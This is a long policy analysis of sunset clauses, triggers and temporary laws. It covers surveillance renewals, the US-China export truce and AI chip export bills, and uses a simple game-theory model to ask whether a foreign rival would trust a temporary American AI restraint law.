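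American courts had struck down tariffs that Trump imposed under an emergency powers law, and his administration had said it would replace them under another law, Section 301. China's tariff commission also warned that it would watch what the United States did and adjust its own tariffs "as appropriate". This resembles a trigger based on a rival's conduct, but a very loose one, because China did not say which American action would set it off or how large its response would be.

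The American order shows how easily the dates could change. An under secretary signed it, and the bureau issued it without public notice or comment, as export control law allows. The same official could probably end the suspension early in the same way. The bureau had received comments on the original Affiliates Rule but left them for future rulemaking, so if the suspension ends in January, the rule will return in its 2025 form, whatever problems companies have pointed out since.

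### What the matching dates did for confidence

The nearly identical end dates meant that neither government had to drop its restrictions first and risk the other keeping its own. Each could watch the other comply while still holding a restriction that would return on a known day. Both suspensions lasted the full year, which is some evidence that the matching dates worked, but their effect is hard to separate from that of the restrictions themselves. American manufacturers needed Chinese rare earths, and Chinese companies with listed owners needed American goods, so both governments had reason to keep the truce even without an end date.

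The two sides did not gain enough confidence to make the suspension permanent, or even to agree on another full year. A company that places an order at a random moment in a one-year truce has an average of six months left before the truce expires, compared with one month in a two-month truce. A month may be enough time to stockpile magnets, but it is too short to justify building a factory.

A known end date also gives both sides a reason to use the truce to prepare for its end. The United States can look for rare earths elsewhere, and China can work on replacing American chips. Each side may then see the other's preparations as a sign that it does not expect the truce to last. In theory, a known end date can weaken cooperation well before it arrives.

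Each side could also add restrictions that the truce did not cover. In mid-November, about a week after the extensions, the Commerce Department released an interim rule to close a loophole in its AI chip controls (Dille, 2026, *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*). Chinese experts quoted in *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* (Ma, 2026) had just urged Washington to stop using new restrictions as bargaining leverage. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, but the disputes over AI chips and export controls remained open (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

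The truce was easier to extend than the surveillance laws, which a single chamber of Congress could force to lapse. Each government could extend its side with a few signatures. This made an accidental breakdown less likely, but it also meant that each side's confidence in the truce depended on the other leader's intentions.

### Why Congress wants to bind the president

American policy on AI chips changed direction several times in 2025, as Khawam (2026) describes in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars*. In April the Trump administration said it would ban sales to China of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to fall just below the existing limits. A few months later it allowed them. In December it announced that it would also permit the much more powerful H200, and in January 2026 the Commerce Department replaced its presumption against such sales with case-by-case review. The new rule capped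 each chip's sales to China at half its American sales, which would still have let China buy nearly 900,000 H200-equivalent chips, about twice what its own factories were expected to make in 2026.

David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to have a reason to develop its own chips. Critics thought China would buy American chips and develop its own anyway. Wei Shaojun of the China Semiconductor Industry Association gave them some support when he said that "the purpose of importing is to catch up better".

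Senators Pete Ricketts, a Republican, and Chris Coons, a Democrat, introduced the SAFE CHIPS Act in early December 2025, days before Trump approved the H200. The bill would require the Commerce Department to refuse licences for chips more advanced than those China could already buy. After 30 months the department could relax its rules, but it would have to brief Congress a month before any change took effect.

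The SAFE CHIPS Act has made little progress. In July 2026, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) named three bills that would go into an amendment to the Senate's defence bill, and the SAFE CHIPS Act was not one of them. The bill will lapse in early January unless Congress passes it. Ricketts has also co-sponsored the AI OVERWATCH Act, which was one of the three.

### The revision clause of the AI OVERWATCH Act

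The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the House version of the AI OVERWATCH Act in January 2026 by 42 votes to 2. Republican Senator Jim Banks introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) in April. The Senate bill sorts data-centre chips mainly by "total processing performance", which is roughly how many trillion operations a chip can do each second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. The H200 does about 1,980 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800. Nvidia's newer Blackwell-generation B200 scores about 36,000.

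The bill treats two groups of chips differently:

- "Covered" chips score 4,800 or more, or reach a lower score with high density. A chip with fast enough memory or connections to other chips is also covered, whatever its score. The Commerce Department could license them for China only after giving Congress at least 30 days' notice and certifying, among other things, that the buyer would not help the Chinese military.
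- "Restricted" chips score 21,000 or more, or have very high density. The department would have to refuse every licence. The same goes for any chip first marketed after 1 January 2026 that meets the main performance limits for the covered group, so Nvidia could not design a new chip to fit just under the 21,000 limit.

The department could not change these numbers at first. Its power to do so would begin 24 months after the government sent Congress an "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy", a plan for staying ahead of China. Each change would then have to meet three conditions:

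1. It must not harm national security.
2. At least 30 days before it takes effect, the department must consult two congressional committees and send them an updated strategy.
3. A committee of the agencies that handle export controls must approve it by majority vote.

Delivering the strategy to Congress would also start a second period, of 14 days. The bill would cancel existing licences for covered chips and require the department to refuse new ones until that period ended. The bill sets no deadline for the strategy, so the executive would decide when both periods began. An administration eager to allow H200 sales could send a thin document within days and resume licensing two weeks later. One that wanted a longer freeze could justify waiting by pointing out that the strategy must assess Chinese chip production in fiscal 2027, which does not end until September of that year.

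For the fastest chips, a delay in submitting the strategy would only push back the first date on which the limits could be revised. If the government submitted the strategy after 20 January 2027, that date would fall after Trump's term. Khawam expected the lock to last for most of Trump's presidency, but the lock could outlast the presidency because the bill is passing later than its sponsors had hoped.

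The requirement to notify Congress is weaker than it looks. It copies the law on arms sales, under which Congress has 30 days to pass a resolution against a sale. The president can veto the resolution, so opponents need two-thirds of both chambers to block a sale. Members have introduced about 300 such resolutions since the 1970s without blocking one. Congress does have influence earlier in the arms sales process, because the State Department usually waits until senior committee members have dropped their objections, but the chip bill does not require this custom.

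### The version in the defence bill

On 3 December 2026 Senator Tim Scott, chairman of the Banking Committee, backed the chip measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reported that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the leaders needed. Two other measures would be added to the defense bill alongside the AI OVERWATCH Act. One would require companies to track exported chips, and the other would restrict sales of chipmaking machines.

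Faisal describes the ban on Blackwell-class chips as lasting at least 18 months. The April text had no end date for that ban, only the 24-month lock on the numbers that define it. The 18 months may therefore be either a shorter lock, after which officials could raise the limit, or a sunset clause that would end the ban.

The measures could still fail. Congress dropped a similar proposal, the GAIN AI Act, from last year's defence bill after the White House and Nvidia lobbied against it. This year's defence bill has also divided both chambers over other matters.

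### What a known end tells China

Under the SAFE CHIPS Act, China would know the earliest date it could expect better chips, which would be June 2029 if Congress passed the act in December 2026. The Commerce Department would regain the power to approve sales then, but it could still refuse. A Chinese AI company could plan for the 30 months without better chips, but it would not know whether it could buy them afterwards.

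Few such companies could wait 30 months. They would buy from Huawei, rent computing power abroad or turn to smugglers, and Chinese chipmakers would face less foreign competition during that time. The end date might make investors in those chipmakers more cautious, since a new factory can take two or three years to build and might open just as American chips returned. But Beijing can protect the chipmakers by restricting imports. It told Chinese companies not to buy the H20 in 2025, and made them pause their H200 orders after Trump approved the sales. The end date would therefore probably do little to slow China's chip industry.

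The AI OVERWATCH Act would make US policy on the H200 harder for China to predict and policy on Blackwell easier to predict. The freeze on covered chips could last two weeks or two years, depending on when the president sent the strategy, and he could use that timing in trade talks. He could not lawfully offer Blackwell chips while the limits were locked. This would make an American refusal to sell them more believable, but it would also deprive American negotiators of an offer that China might make concessions to get.

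The value of a promised date also depends on how fast AI develops. If AI can replace the best human AI researchers in 2027, as the AI Futures Project forecasts, a promise of chips in 2028 or 2029 would be worth little to China, because the chips would arrive after China most wanted them. On a slower forecast, such as full automation around 2040, China could accept a wait of two or three years much more easily.

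The defence bill could become law only weeks before the truce runs out on 10 January. The suspensions included no promise of chips for China, so a statutory ban would not violate them. But in July Beijing denounced the three chip measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). It could respond simply by letting 10 January pass, and its rare earth controls would return.

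## What the cases share and what wider studies of sunset laws found

In most of the cases so far, the measure outlasted its first end date, or a trigger went off and little changed.

| Case | Device | Term or trigger | What was meant to happen | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PATRIOT Act powers, 2001 | Sunset clause | About four years | Congress would reconsider its emergency powers | Fourteen provisions became permanent; the last three powers lapsed in 2020 |
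| Section 702, 2008 | Sunset clause | Usually two to six years | Congress would weigh the programme again each time | Seven renewals, five of them changing only the date; lapsed in June 2026, but collection continued |
| Spaceflight learning period, 2004 | End date on a ban on most passenger-safety rules | Eight years | The FAA would write rules once companies had experience | Repeated extensions, now to 2028 |
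| Australian cloning ban, 2002 | Mandatory review | After about three years | An independent committee would re-examine the law | Parliament legalised research cloning in 2006 |
| American nuclear test ban, 1992 | Rival-conduct trigger | Any foreign test after September 1996 | The ban would hold while other countries abstained | India's 1998 test lifted the ban, but the United States did not test |
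| American anti-satellite test ban, 1985 | Rival-conduct trigger | A new Soviet test | The ban would hold while the Soviet Union abstained | The Soviet Union did not test, and the United States cancelled the weapon |
| EU compute threshold, 2024 | Commission power to revise | "When necessary" | The number would follow the technology | Unchanged in July 2026 |
| Draft Great American AI Act, 2026 | Sunset clause | Three years | Congress would have to return to the subject | Its sponsors replaced it with a bill whose preemption has no end date |
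| US-China export truce, 2025 | End date on suspended restrictions | One year | Both sides would gain time to negotiate | A two-month extension, to January 2027 |

The most common result was renewal with almost nothing changed but the expiry date, which is easier to agree on than new terms. This happened in twelve of the sixteen surveillance renewals, the spaceflight extensions since 2023 and the extension of the export truce.

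Laws sometimes lapsed because of a dispute over another issue, as Section 702 did in 2026, and a savings clause could keep the activity going. Triggers could be just as weak in practice. After the fatal SpaceShipTwo crash of 2014, the FAA could have proposed a safety rule but did not.

These cases overrepresent laws that people fought over, because a quiet renewal after a careful review attracts little notice.

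### How often temporary laws end

The best counts come from American states, which regularly conduct sunset reviews of agencies and licensing boards. *Sunset Legislation in the States*, a study for the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, covers 505 reviews in eleven states between 2005 and 2014. About 21 percent of the reviews (104) ended a board or a law.

Ohio accounts for most of those endings. It reviews many small boards and temporary committees, and it ended 79 in 274 reviews. In the other ten states, about 11 percent of reviews led to an ending, and Alaska, Arizona, Connecticut and Delaware ended nothing in 48 reviews. A board's work can also continue after the board is abolished. Maryland abolished its board for electrologists, who remove hair with an electric current, but gave its work to a committee under the state nursing board.

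States often make changes when they renew. In a small and unscientific sample of 15 reports, seven led to renewal with significant changes or recommendations and five to renewal without them. Texas reviewed 13 state bodies in its 2024–25 cycle, and Knee Center's *There Goes the Sun* (2026) reports that legislators adopted a substantial share of the recommendations. This record looks better than that of the surveillance deadlines, probably because the Texas review commission holds hearings and gives legislators a list of proposed changes before the end date, much as the Lockhart committee did in Australia.

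Nobody has a comparable count for Congress. Adler and Walker point out that no federal repository tracks temporary laws, and Gersen had only individual examples, with varied outcomes. Congress extended a tax credit for hiring certain workers despite extensive evidence that the credit had little or no effect on hiring, but let a tax break for employer-provided legal services expire in 1992. It made extensive changes to the law on toxic waste sites when renewing it in 1986, and has renewed other programmes by changing only the expiry date.

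End dates have become much more common in tax law. *Lasting Legislation* (Kysar, 2011) cites official lists showing 18 federal tax provisions due to expire in 1990 and 69 in 2010. The effects of temporary provisions often outlast the provisions. In a 2008 bill to renew a group of expiring tax breaks, mostly for one or two years, about 35 percent of the provisions would have affected the budget for a full decade.

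*Unintended Legislative Inertia* (Eyal-Cohen, 2021) describes how repeated extension can entrench a temporary law. It traces a large public subsidy that began as a local fix for a temporary problem and grew in size and scope until it became extremely difficult to repeal.

The wider evidence therefore supports part of the pattern in the table. Most measures remain in force past their end dates, at least in the states, but legislatures don't always renew them unchanged.

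### How the assault weapons ban lapsed

*The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* argues that judging a temporary law properly requires understanding how uncertain its renewal is. The title refers to a theory of lawmaking, associated with the political scientist Keith Krehbiel, that focuses on the "pivotal" legislators whose votes decide whether a bill becomes law.

In the US Senate, most bills need 60 of the 100 votes to end debate. A group of 41 senators can therefore protect a permanent law by blocking its repeal. If the law has a sunset clause, 41 senators can end it by blocking its renewal, so it needs 60 supporters to survive.

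The 1994 ban on certain assault weapons was due to lapse in September 2004. That March, the Senate voted 52 to 47 to extend it for another ten years, as an amendment to a bill protecting gun makers and sellers from lawsuits. The bill's supporters then turned against the whole bill to stop the extension, and the Senate rejected it 90 to 8. President George W. Bush had said he would sign a renewal, but House leaders did not hold a vote on one, and the ban lapsed.

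If the ban had been permanent, its opponents would have needed a repeal bill, which could hardly have passed that Senate, so the sunset clause probably decided the outcome. A law's lapse is therefore poor evidence that the legislature judged it a failure.

The ban was also a poor experiment. It exempted weapons and large magazines that people already owned, so millions stayed in circulation. Ten years was probably too short for its full effect on crime to appear.

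### Whether sunset laws improve government

Supporters of state sunset laws hope that regular review will close a few boards and, more broadly, make government cheaper and better by requiring agencies to prove their worth.

The evidence on whether sunset laws save money is mixed. *Sunset Legislation in the States* cites a 2009 dissertation by Jonathan Waller, which found that states with sunset laws spent slightly less than the others, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. A Nevada study estimated that sunset reviews saved Texas $783.7 million over 27 years and cost only $28.6 million. That is a good return, but savings of about $29 million a year are tiny relative to Texas's budget.

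Quandt and Jones (2026) found a far larger effect on the economy as a whole. Their study, *An Iridescent Sunset*, is the data release for a 2025 journal article and uses state figures from 1963 to 2021. It distinguishes between laws that set end dates for agencies, laws that set them for regulations, and resets led by a governor. Its main method, difference-in-differences, compares the change in output per person in states that adopted a sunset law with the change in other states. If output per person grew by 30 percent in adopting states and 20 percent in similar states, the method attributes the extra ten percentage points to the law. This is valid only if, without the law, the adopting states would have grown at the same rate as the others.

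Summaries of the study give very different results. Quandt's summary, published by the Archbridge Institute, puts the average gain at about 27 percent of output per person, or $9,000, within ten years. The data release gives 59.8 percent, or $14,000. In *New Research*, the Cicero Institute, the think tank that employs Quandt, gives a range of 27 to 60 percent for agency-based laws.

Even the lowest figure is hard to believe. A gain of 27 percent in ten years means about 2.4 percentage points of extra growth a year, enough to more than double the usual American rate of around 2 percent. Budget savings on the Texas scale could not produce that gain, so nearly all of it would have to come from lighter or better regulation.

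The comparison is also fragile. Most states adopted sunset laws within about five years, leaving few others to compare them with. Oil prices also swung widely in those years, and Alaska, which has a sunset law, began sending oil through its new pipeline in 1977. Statistical controls may not fully remove such effects. When Quandt and Jones excluded states without a good match, the average gain became much smaller. Some groups of adopters showed losses.

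Their second method, synthetic control, compares one state with a weighted mix of others that resembled it before the law. Only Tennessee showed a robust gain, of about $3,000 per person after 1991. Its rule is unusually strict, since regulations expire within a year unless the legislature renews them. But the gain could have other causes, and results were inconclusive for New Hampshire and Utah, which also put end dates on regulations.

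Their more modest suggestion, that sunset reviews bring a one-time clear-out, is easier to accept. On this view, the first round removes the weakest agencies and rules, and agencies then learn how to survive. This would help explain why several states repealed their sunset laws or replaced them with milder audits. If so, even a real gain in the states would be weak evidence about a first law on a new technology, which has no backlog to clear.

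### Learning from a trial or lobbying at every renewal

Gersen favors sunset clauses mainly because they let legislatures learn. He compares them to venture capital, where investors fund a new company in stages so that they can stop if it disappoints. A legislature that must vote twice will know more the second time. It can also respond to a frightening event at once without committing itself permanently, which is useful because people tend to overestimate dangers that are new and vivid. Lobbyists also have more reason to be honest if they will need the same legislators' votes again in a few years.

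Kysar disagrees on all three points. Congress can learn from experience without an end date, because it can amend a permanent law. In 1993 it wrote into law a ban on entry by HIV-positive foreigners, and in 2008 it removed the ban after scientific opinion changed. This example is weaker than Kysar suggests, because the correction took fifteen years.

Kysar also argues that people often react too little to a new danger. They give distant losses less weight than immediate costs, and they dismiss evidence that conflicts with their beliefs. They may also see a new restriction on a familiar product as a bigger threat than the product itself. The first law may then be too weak, and an end date could make things worse.

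Kysar's strongest argument is that each end date gives interest groups a reason to pay for access and campaigns, and gives legislators a reason to keep them waiting. A threat to let a tax break lapse is more believable than a threat to repeal it, because a lapse requires no vote. One lobbyist said of temporary tax provisions, "you always have someone who will help pay the mortgage". A member of Congress, asked why the tax breaks were not permanent, replied, "Why, I'd lose all my friends!" After nearly three decades of renewals, President Obama proposed making the research tax credit permanent, but Senate Republicans wrote to ask instead for another extension and a more generous credit.

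These are anecdotes, but they fit tax law well. They fit surveillance less well, because intelligence agencies do not finance campaigns. Some renewals also followed new information, such as Snowden's leak. The spaceflight case counts against Gersen, because Congress extended the learning period despite RAND's advice, and repeated dealings with Congress did not lead the companies to share their accident data.

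Gersen and Kysar disagree less about new technologies than it first appears. Gersen accepts that legislators may ignore what they learn, and that the evidence on renewals is mixed. Kysar generally prefers permanent laws, but less strongly for emergencies and experiments, and a first law on a new technology is usually an experiment. Kysar's practical objection still applies, because the legislature has to decide how long the law will last before it knows how fast the facts will change.

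Adding an end date, which is also supposed to help a law pass, did not increase overall support in an experiment by Underhill and Ayres (2022). Liberals became more willing to support conservative laws, with no matching change among conservatives. Bargaining in a legislature differs from an experiment, and the PATRIOT Act probably needed its sunset clause to pass. But the three-year limit in the June 2026 AI draft won over few of the draft's opponents.

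### Regular renewal of agencies' powers

Adler and Walker want Congress to go back to renewing the laws that give federal regulators their powers on a regular schedule. Their concern is partly democratic, because an agency can use an old power to make a rule the current Congress would not pass.

Congress can also control agencies through tools such as hearings and spending limits, but these are better suited to stopping an agency than to improving the law it works under. Around 2000, for example, clauses in yearly spending bills restricted the Environmental Protection Agency's work on greenhouse gases but could not update the Clean Air Act.

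Adler and Walker accept that in some fields the drawbacks of mandatory renewal may outweigh its benefits, so they do not want an end date for every regulator. Congress could also use a "hammer" provision, which typically imposes an unwelcome rule if officials miss a deadline.

Many federal programmes already have a weaker kind of end date, which applies only to the law authorising Congress to fund them. Congress often keeps funding them after that authorisation expires, so nothing happens on the date. Activity continues after its law has expired on a much larger scale here than in the Section 702 programme, and without a savings clause.

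The proposal would therefore depend on regulators actually lapsing if Congress did not renew them by their end dates. But if Congress could not agree on Section 702, which leaders of both parties wanted to keep, it would probably struggle to renew dozens of regulators on time. Some would lapse by accident, and many would get short extensions.

*The Case for Contingent Regulatory Sunsets* (Manns, 2025) proposes a narrower approach, in which major regulations would face periodic cost-benefit reviews and a conditional sunset. Inspectors general, the watchdogs inside federal agencies, would first test the reviews in a pilot study. Starting with a trial is sensible, given how little anyone knows about federal sunset clauses.

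### Emergency reviews that Congress did not hold

A review duty can fail more completely than a sunset clause, because a legislature can ignore it. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 lets the president use special powers after declaring an emergency. It requires each chamber of Congress to meet every six months to consider a vote on ending the emergency. For more than four decades, Congress generally ignored this duty, and the emergencies continued.

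The act also ends each emergency after a year unless the president renews it. This resembles a sunset clause, except that the president, who holds the emergency powers, also decides whether to keep them. Jimmy Carter declared an emergency over Iran in November 1979, and presidents renewed it every year for more than four decades.

Congress originally had a stronger check, because the two chambers could end an emergency without the president's agreement. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that this kind of legislative veto was unconstitutional, and Congress then changed the act to require a resolution that the president can veto. In 2019 both chambers voted to end the emergency that President Trump had declared to build a border wall. Trump vetoed the resolution, and the House could not override the veto.

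The act lets members force a vote, but the House has also found a way to avoid one. In March 2025 it faced a possible vote on an emergency that Trump had used to impose tariffs. The Republican majority passed a rule that the remaining days of that year's session would not count as calendar days toward the deadline for a vote, so the deadline never arrived.

Australia's cloning law was better designed because it assigned the review to an independent committee. Under the National Emergencies Act, Congress assigned the review to itself and set no penalty for neglecting it.

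### Automatic consequences that Congress undid

Automatic triggers are meant to avoid this problem, because the consequence follows without a further decision. But Congress can pass a law to cancel that consequence, as it did repeatedly with Medicare's formula for doctors' pay.

A 1985 law set yearly limits on the federal deficit, falling to zero by 1991, with automatic spending cuts if the deficit exceeded them. Congress moved the zero-deficit target to 1993 in 1987, then replaced the system in 1990. In 2011 it scheduled automatic cuts of about $1.2 trillion over a decade, to take effect if a special committee failed to agree on savings. The committee failed and the cuts began in March 2013, but Congress eased them later that year and again in 2015, 2018 and 2019.

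A 2010 law requires automatic cuts when new tax and spending laws add to the deficit. Kysar notes that the law excluded many expiring tax cuts from the start. In December 2017 Congress also exempted the large tax cut it had just passed. Kysar attributes these exceptions to Congress enforcing its budget rules on itself, which lets it set them aside whenever political pressure is strong enough.

The 2013 cuts did happen, however, and each later round of relief required a new agreement. An automatic consequence can therefore change the bargaining even if it does not last.

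The sanctions on India and Pakistan followed a similar course. A 1994 law required the president to punish any country outside the five recognised nuclear powers that exploded a nuclear device. The penalties included ending most aid, arms sales and government-backed credit, and the president had no general power to waive them. India's test in May 1998 therefore triggered the sanctions as well as lifting the American test ban, and Pakistan soon faced the same penalties.

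The sanctions soon threatened American wheat sales to Pakistan. In July, about two months after the first test, Congress exempted credit for food exports, with the Senate voting 98 to 0. In October it let the president waive many of the other sanctions for a year, and in 1999 it gave him a broader power to waive them, with no end date. President George W. Bush lifted the remaining test-related sanctions in September 2001, when he wanted Pakistan's help after the 11 September attacks.

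Congress had written the 1994 law to stop presidents from excusing a country for diplomatic reasons. That worked for a few months. Congress then restored the president's discretion because the automatic penalty was hurting American farmers, and the trigger had no provision for considering that harm.

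## Whether a foreign rival would believe a restraint law that can change

Congress weakened its automatic sanctions on India and Pakistan within months. If the United States passed a restraint law on AI and asked China to match it, Chinese officials would have to allow for a similar reversal. They would need to judge how long the American law was likely to last, and how badly placed China would be if it ended.

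End dates and triggers make a law easier to undo, and in a simple model this makes the law less believable, up to a point. But some research on treaties suggests that a limited promise can be more credible than an unlimited one when circumstances are likely to change.

### A model of mutual restraint

In a simple model, the United States and China each decide every year whether to hold back from some kind of AI development. China's benefit for the year is *R* if both hold back, *P* if neither does, and *T* if only the United States does. *T* is larger than *R*, and *R* is larger than *P*, so China gains for a year by cheating, but mutual restraint is better for it than no restraint.

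The United States carries out its half of the restraint through a law that survives from one year to the next with probability *q*. If the law ends, or if China cheats, neither country ever holds back again and China gets *P* every year. China values each year at a fraction *d* of the year before.

Let *V* be what China gains from continuing to hold back, compared with a world without restraint. It gains *R* − *P* this year, and with probability *q* it will be in the same position next year. So

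*V* = (*R* − *P*) + *dqV*, which gives *V* = (*R* − *P*)/(1 − *dq*).

Cheating gains *T* − *P* once and nothing afterwards. China therefore holds back if *V* is at least *T* − *P*, which rearranges to

*dq* ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*).

Because *d* and *q* are multiplied together, a patient country facing an unreliable law behaves like an impatient country facing a reliable one.

Suppose *d* is 0.9, and count everything in units of *R* − *P*, so that a year of mutual restraint is worth 1. If a permanent law has a 2 percent chance of repeal each year, continued restraint is worth 1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.98), or about 8.5.

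Now suppose the law has a five-year sunset clause, with an 80 percent chance of renewal at each deadline and no risk of repeal in between. Each five-year term is worth about 4.1 at its start. With the chance of further terms included, the law's value just after renewal is 4.1/(1 − 0.8 × 0.9^5), or about 7.8. The value then falls as the deadline approaches.

| Year of the term | Value of continued restraint |
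|---|---|
| 1 | 7.8 |
| 2 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 7.2 |
| 4 | 6.9 |
| 5 | 6.6 |

If the gain from cheating, *T* − *P*, is 7, China keeps to the bargain under the permanent law but cheats in the fifth year of the temporary one. It would not cheat in the fourth year, even though keeping to the bargain from then on is worth only 6.9, because waiting a year and then cheating is worth 1 + 0.9 × 7, or 7.3.

If members of Congress expect China to cheat in the fifth year, they have a reason to repeal the law after the fourth. The fourth year would then be the last, and China would have to choose between a final year of restraint, worth 1, and cheating, worth 7. It would cheat, so Congress would want to repeal the law after the third year, and so on back to the first. Restraint would therefore fail from the start, even though both countries wanted it and the law would probably have been renewed.

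The result is sensitive to the numbers. An 83 percent chance of renewal would be enough to prevent the collapse, and the permanent law would also fail if its yearly risk of repeal rose above 4.8 percent. The comparison also favours the permanent law, because an 80 percent chance of renewal every five years equals a yearly risk of about 4.4 percent, compared with 2 percent for the permanent law. A renewal chance of about 90 percent would make the two risks equal, and restraint would then be worth about 8.1 in the final year. Most of the gap between the two laws therefore comes from the sunset law's lower overall chance of survival, and only a little from putting all its risk on one date.

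Nobody knows how likely an AI restraint law would be to last. Congress renewed Section 702 at seven of its eight deadlines, but several renewals lasted only days or months, and the intelligence agencies were asking for them. AI companies would probably lobby against renewing a law that restrained them. A permanent law would stay in force unless it was repealed, but a president could stop enforcing it, and China would have to count that as an end to the restraint too.

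### What the model leaves out

In the model, the United States notices cheating within a year. If it took two years, China could collect the gain of 7 twice, worth about 13 in all, and even the permanent law would fail. In this example, the extra year does more damage than the sunset clause.

The model also assumes that the law stays equally useful. A compute threshold covers less as training methods improve, so a permanent law with a fixed number may restrain the United States less each year. If the law's benefit to China shrank by a tenth every year, continued restraint would be worth 4.8 at the start, which is less than the temporary law is worth in its final year if Congress keeps it up to date. A rival could reasonably prefer a temporary law that Congress revises to a permanent one that becomes less effective.

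The gain from cheating is uncertain too. If a year's lead in AI gave China a lasting military advantage, the gain could exceed anything restraint offered. But if Chinese leaders thought they would lose control of the system they built, *T* would be lower than *R* and they would have no reason to cheat, however soon the American law expired. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), takes roughly this view and describes a race to superintelligence as one that both sides lose. On this view, persuading the rival of the danger matters more than removing the law's end date.

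Real governments can also resume cooperation after a breakdown. That reduces the harm from mistakes, but also the penalty for cheating. *After the sunset*, an article on temporary legislation, argues that such laws can go on affecting behaviour after they expire. AI companies might keep some safety practices, for instance, though a rival would be unwise to count on it.

### False alarms

A trigger tied to a rival's conduct could release the United States from its restraint even if China had done nothing wrong. If the chance of a false alarm is 5 percent each year, the chance of at least one in ten years is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 percent.

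For China, a false alarm has the same effect as repeal. Adding this risk to the permanent law cuts the value of continued restraint from 8.5 to about 6.2, which is less than the 7 China would gain by cheating. Congress might add the trigger to reassure Americans that they would not be restraining themselves alone, but doing so would give China less reason to comply.

The law could instead require two independent confirmations. If each source gives a false alarm in 5 percent of years, both give one in the same year 0.25 percent of the time. The chance of a wrongful release in ten years drops to about 2.5 percent, and the value of restraint recovers to 8.3.

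This protection also makes real violations harder to confirm, because they too need two detections. If each source detects a violation in a given year with a probability of 80 percent, both detect it with a probability of only 64 percent, so a cheater can expect to continue for longer. With one source, restraint holds if cheating gains China no more than about 5.1 a year. With two sources, the limit is about 5.7. The second source still helps, but much less than one would expect from the false-alarm figures.

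The sources may not be independent either. Two American agencies could rely on the same informant or misread the same satellite photograph. If the second source repeated half of the first one's mistakes, the chance of a wrongful release in ten years would be about 22 percent. Records of a data centre's power use and of chip sales might make a better pair, since they would tend to be wrong for different reasons.

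The United States could also lose its lead if it waited six months for the second confirmation of a report of Chinese cheating. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about that time.

### The case that flexibility helps

In *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* (2019), the political scientist Barbara Koremenos argues that a longer commitment is not necessarily a more serious one. She is responding to the legal scholar Julian Nyarko, who found that American treaties stay in force longer than executive agreements and concluded that treaties signal a stronger commitment. Koremenos objects that agreements Nyarko counts as failed may have ended on the date their members chose. Under common conditions, she writes, "this choice of a finite duration is what makes the commitment credible".

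An end date helps an agreement last mainly when governments are uncertain how its benefits and drawbacks will change. A government that signs a permanent agreement may later find that the drawbacks outweigh the benefits, and break it. If the agreement ends in five years, that government has more reason to wait and renegotiate.

Koremenos's best example is the 1962 International Coffee Agreement, which gave each exporting country a quota. Brazil and Colombia wanted to keep their large shares, while African producers expected to grow and did not want small ones permanently. A limited term let both sides sign. Members changed the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983, and Brazil's share fell from 39.2 percent under the first agreement to 30.8 percent under the last. Although each agreement expired, the cooperation lasted about 25 years. The United States, which joined mainly to keep Latin American economies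 stable during the Cold War, would probably have refused a permanent deal.

Koremenos also studied a random sample of 234 international agreements from 1925 to 2004. About 60 percent dealt with highly uncertain conditions, and those agreements were more likely to have end dates. This fits the claim in *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (Koremenos 2005) that a limited term works as insurance. The sample shows how governments design agreements, but it does not prove that end dates made governments comply. *Uncertainty, Context, and the Duration of International Agreements* adds that the choice of a limited term also depends on the legal arrangements already in place.

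A permanent agreement can also last because it requires little. Koremenos argues that the coffee agreements required the United States to change its policy more than the permanent convention against racial discrimination did. By the same reasoning, China would have little reason to be impressed by a permanent AI law whose threshold was too high to restrain any American company.

The comparison with coffee is limited because importing countries helped to police the quotas, and a country that oversold coffee for a year did not gain a permanent lead. AI development is easier to hide than coffee exports and might produce such a lead.

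The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is closer in subject. The decision due in 1995 on whether to make it permanent gave countries without nuclear weapons some leverage over those that had them, and it was one of Thomas Graham's reasons for opposing the 15 American tests. The deadline encouraged restraint because the country considering a test wanted something from the others at renewal. An AI agreement would also need to offer something members wanted at renewal, such as access to chips, so that its final year encouraged them to comply instead of tempting them to break it.

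### Renewal as a signal

The legal scholar Frank Fagan makes a related argument about domestic laws. According to *Temporary versus Permanent Legislation*, a summary of his work, a temporary law can under certain conditions signal a legislature's commitment to a policy when a permanent law cannot. It can also lead lobbies to reveal information that helps with later extensions. His example is the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002. In *The Role of Lawmakers, Lobbyists, and Scholars in the Normative Evaluation*, Fagan and Faure (2011) accept Kysar's case for permanent tax laws but think Kysar applies it too broadly.

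Fagan's model concerns a legislature and a domestic lobby, but the idea could also apply to a foreign government. A permanent law may survive only because Congress is deadlocked, so its survival is weak evidence of what members want. To renew a law, members must vote for it again and accept the political consequences.

Suppose China thinks Congress is equally likely to be committed to the law, with a 95 percent chance of renewing it each time, or half-hearted, with a 50 percent chance. China would at first put the chance of renewal at 72.5 percent. One renewal would raise this to about 79 percent and a second to about 85 percent, above the 83 percent that the earlier example required.

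With five-year terms, the second renewal would come after ten years, and restraint might have collapsed long before then. A two-year term would provide the signal sooner, but the chance of renewal would have to be about 91 percent to prevent the collapse. The signal is also weaker if members renew the law by attaching a new date to a defence bill they have to pass anyway.

### How reliable American commitments look from China

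The United States has no AI restraint law, so Chinese experts' likely view of one has to be inferred from what they say about other American commitments.

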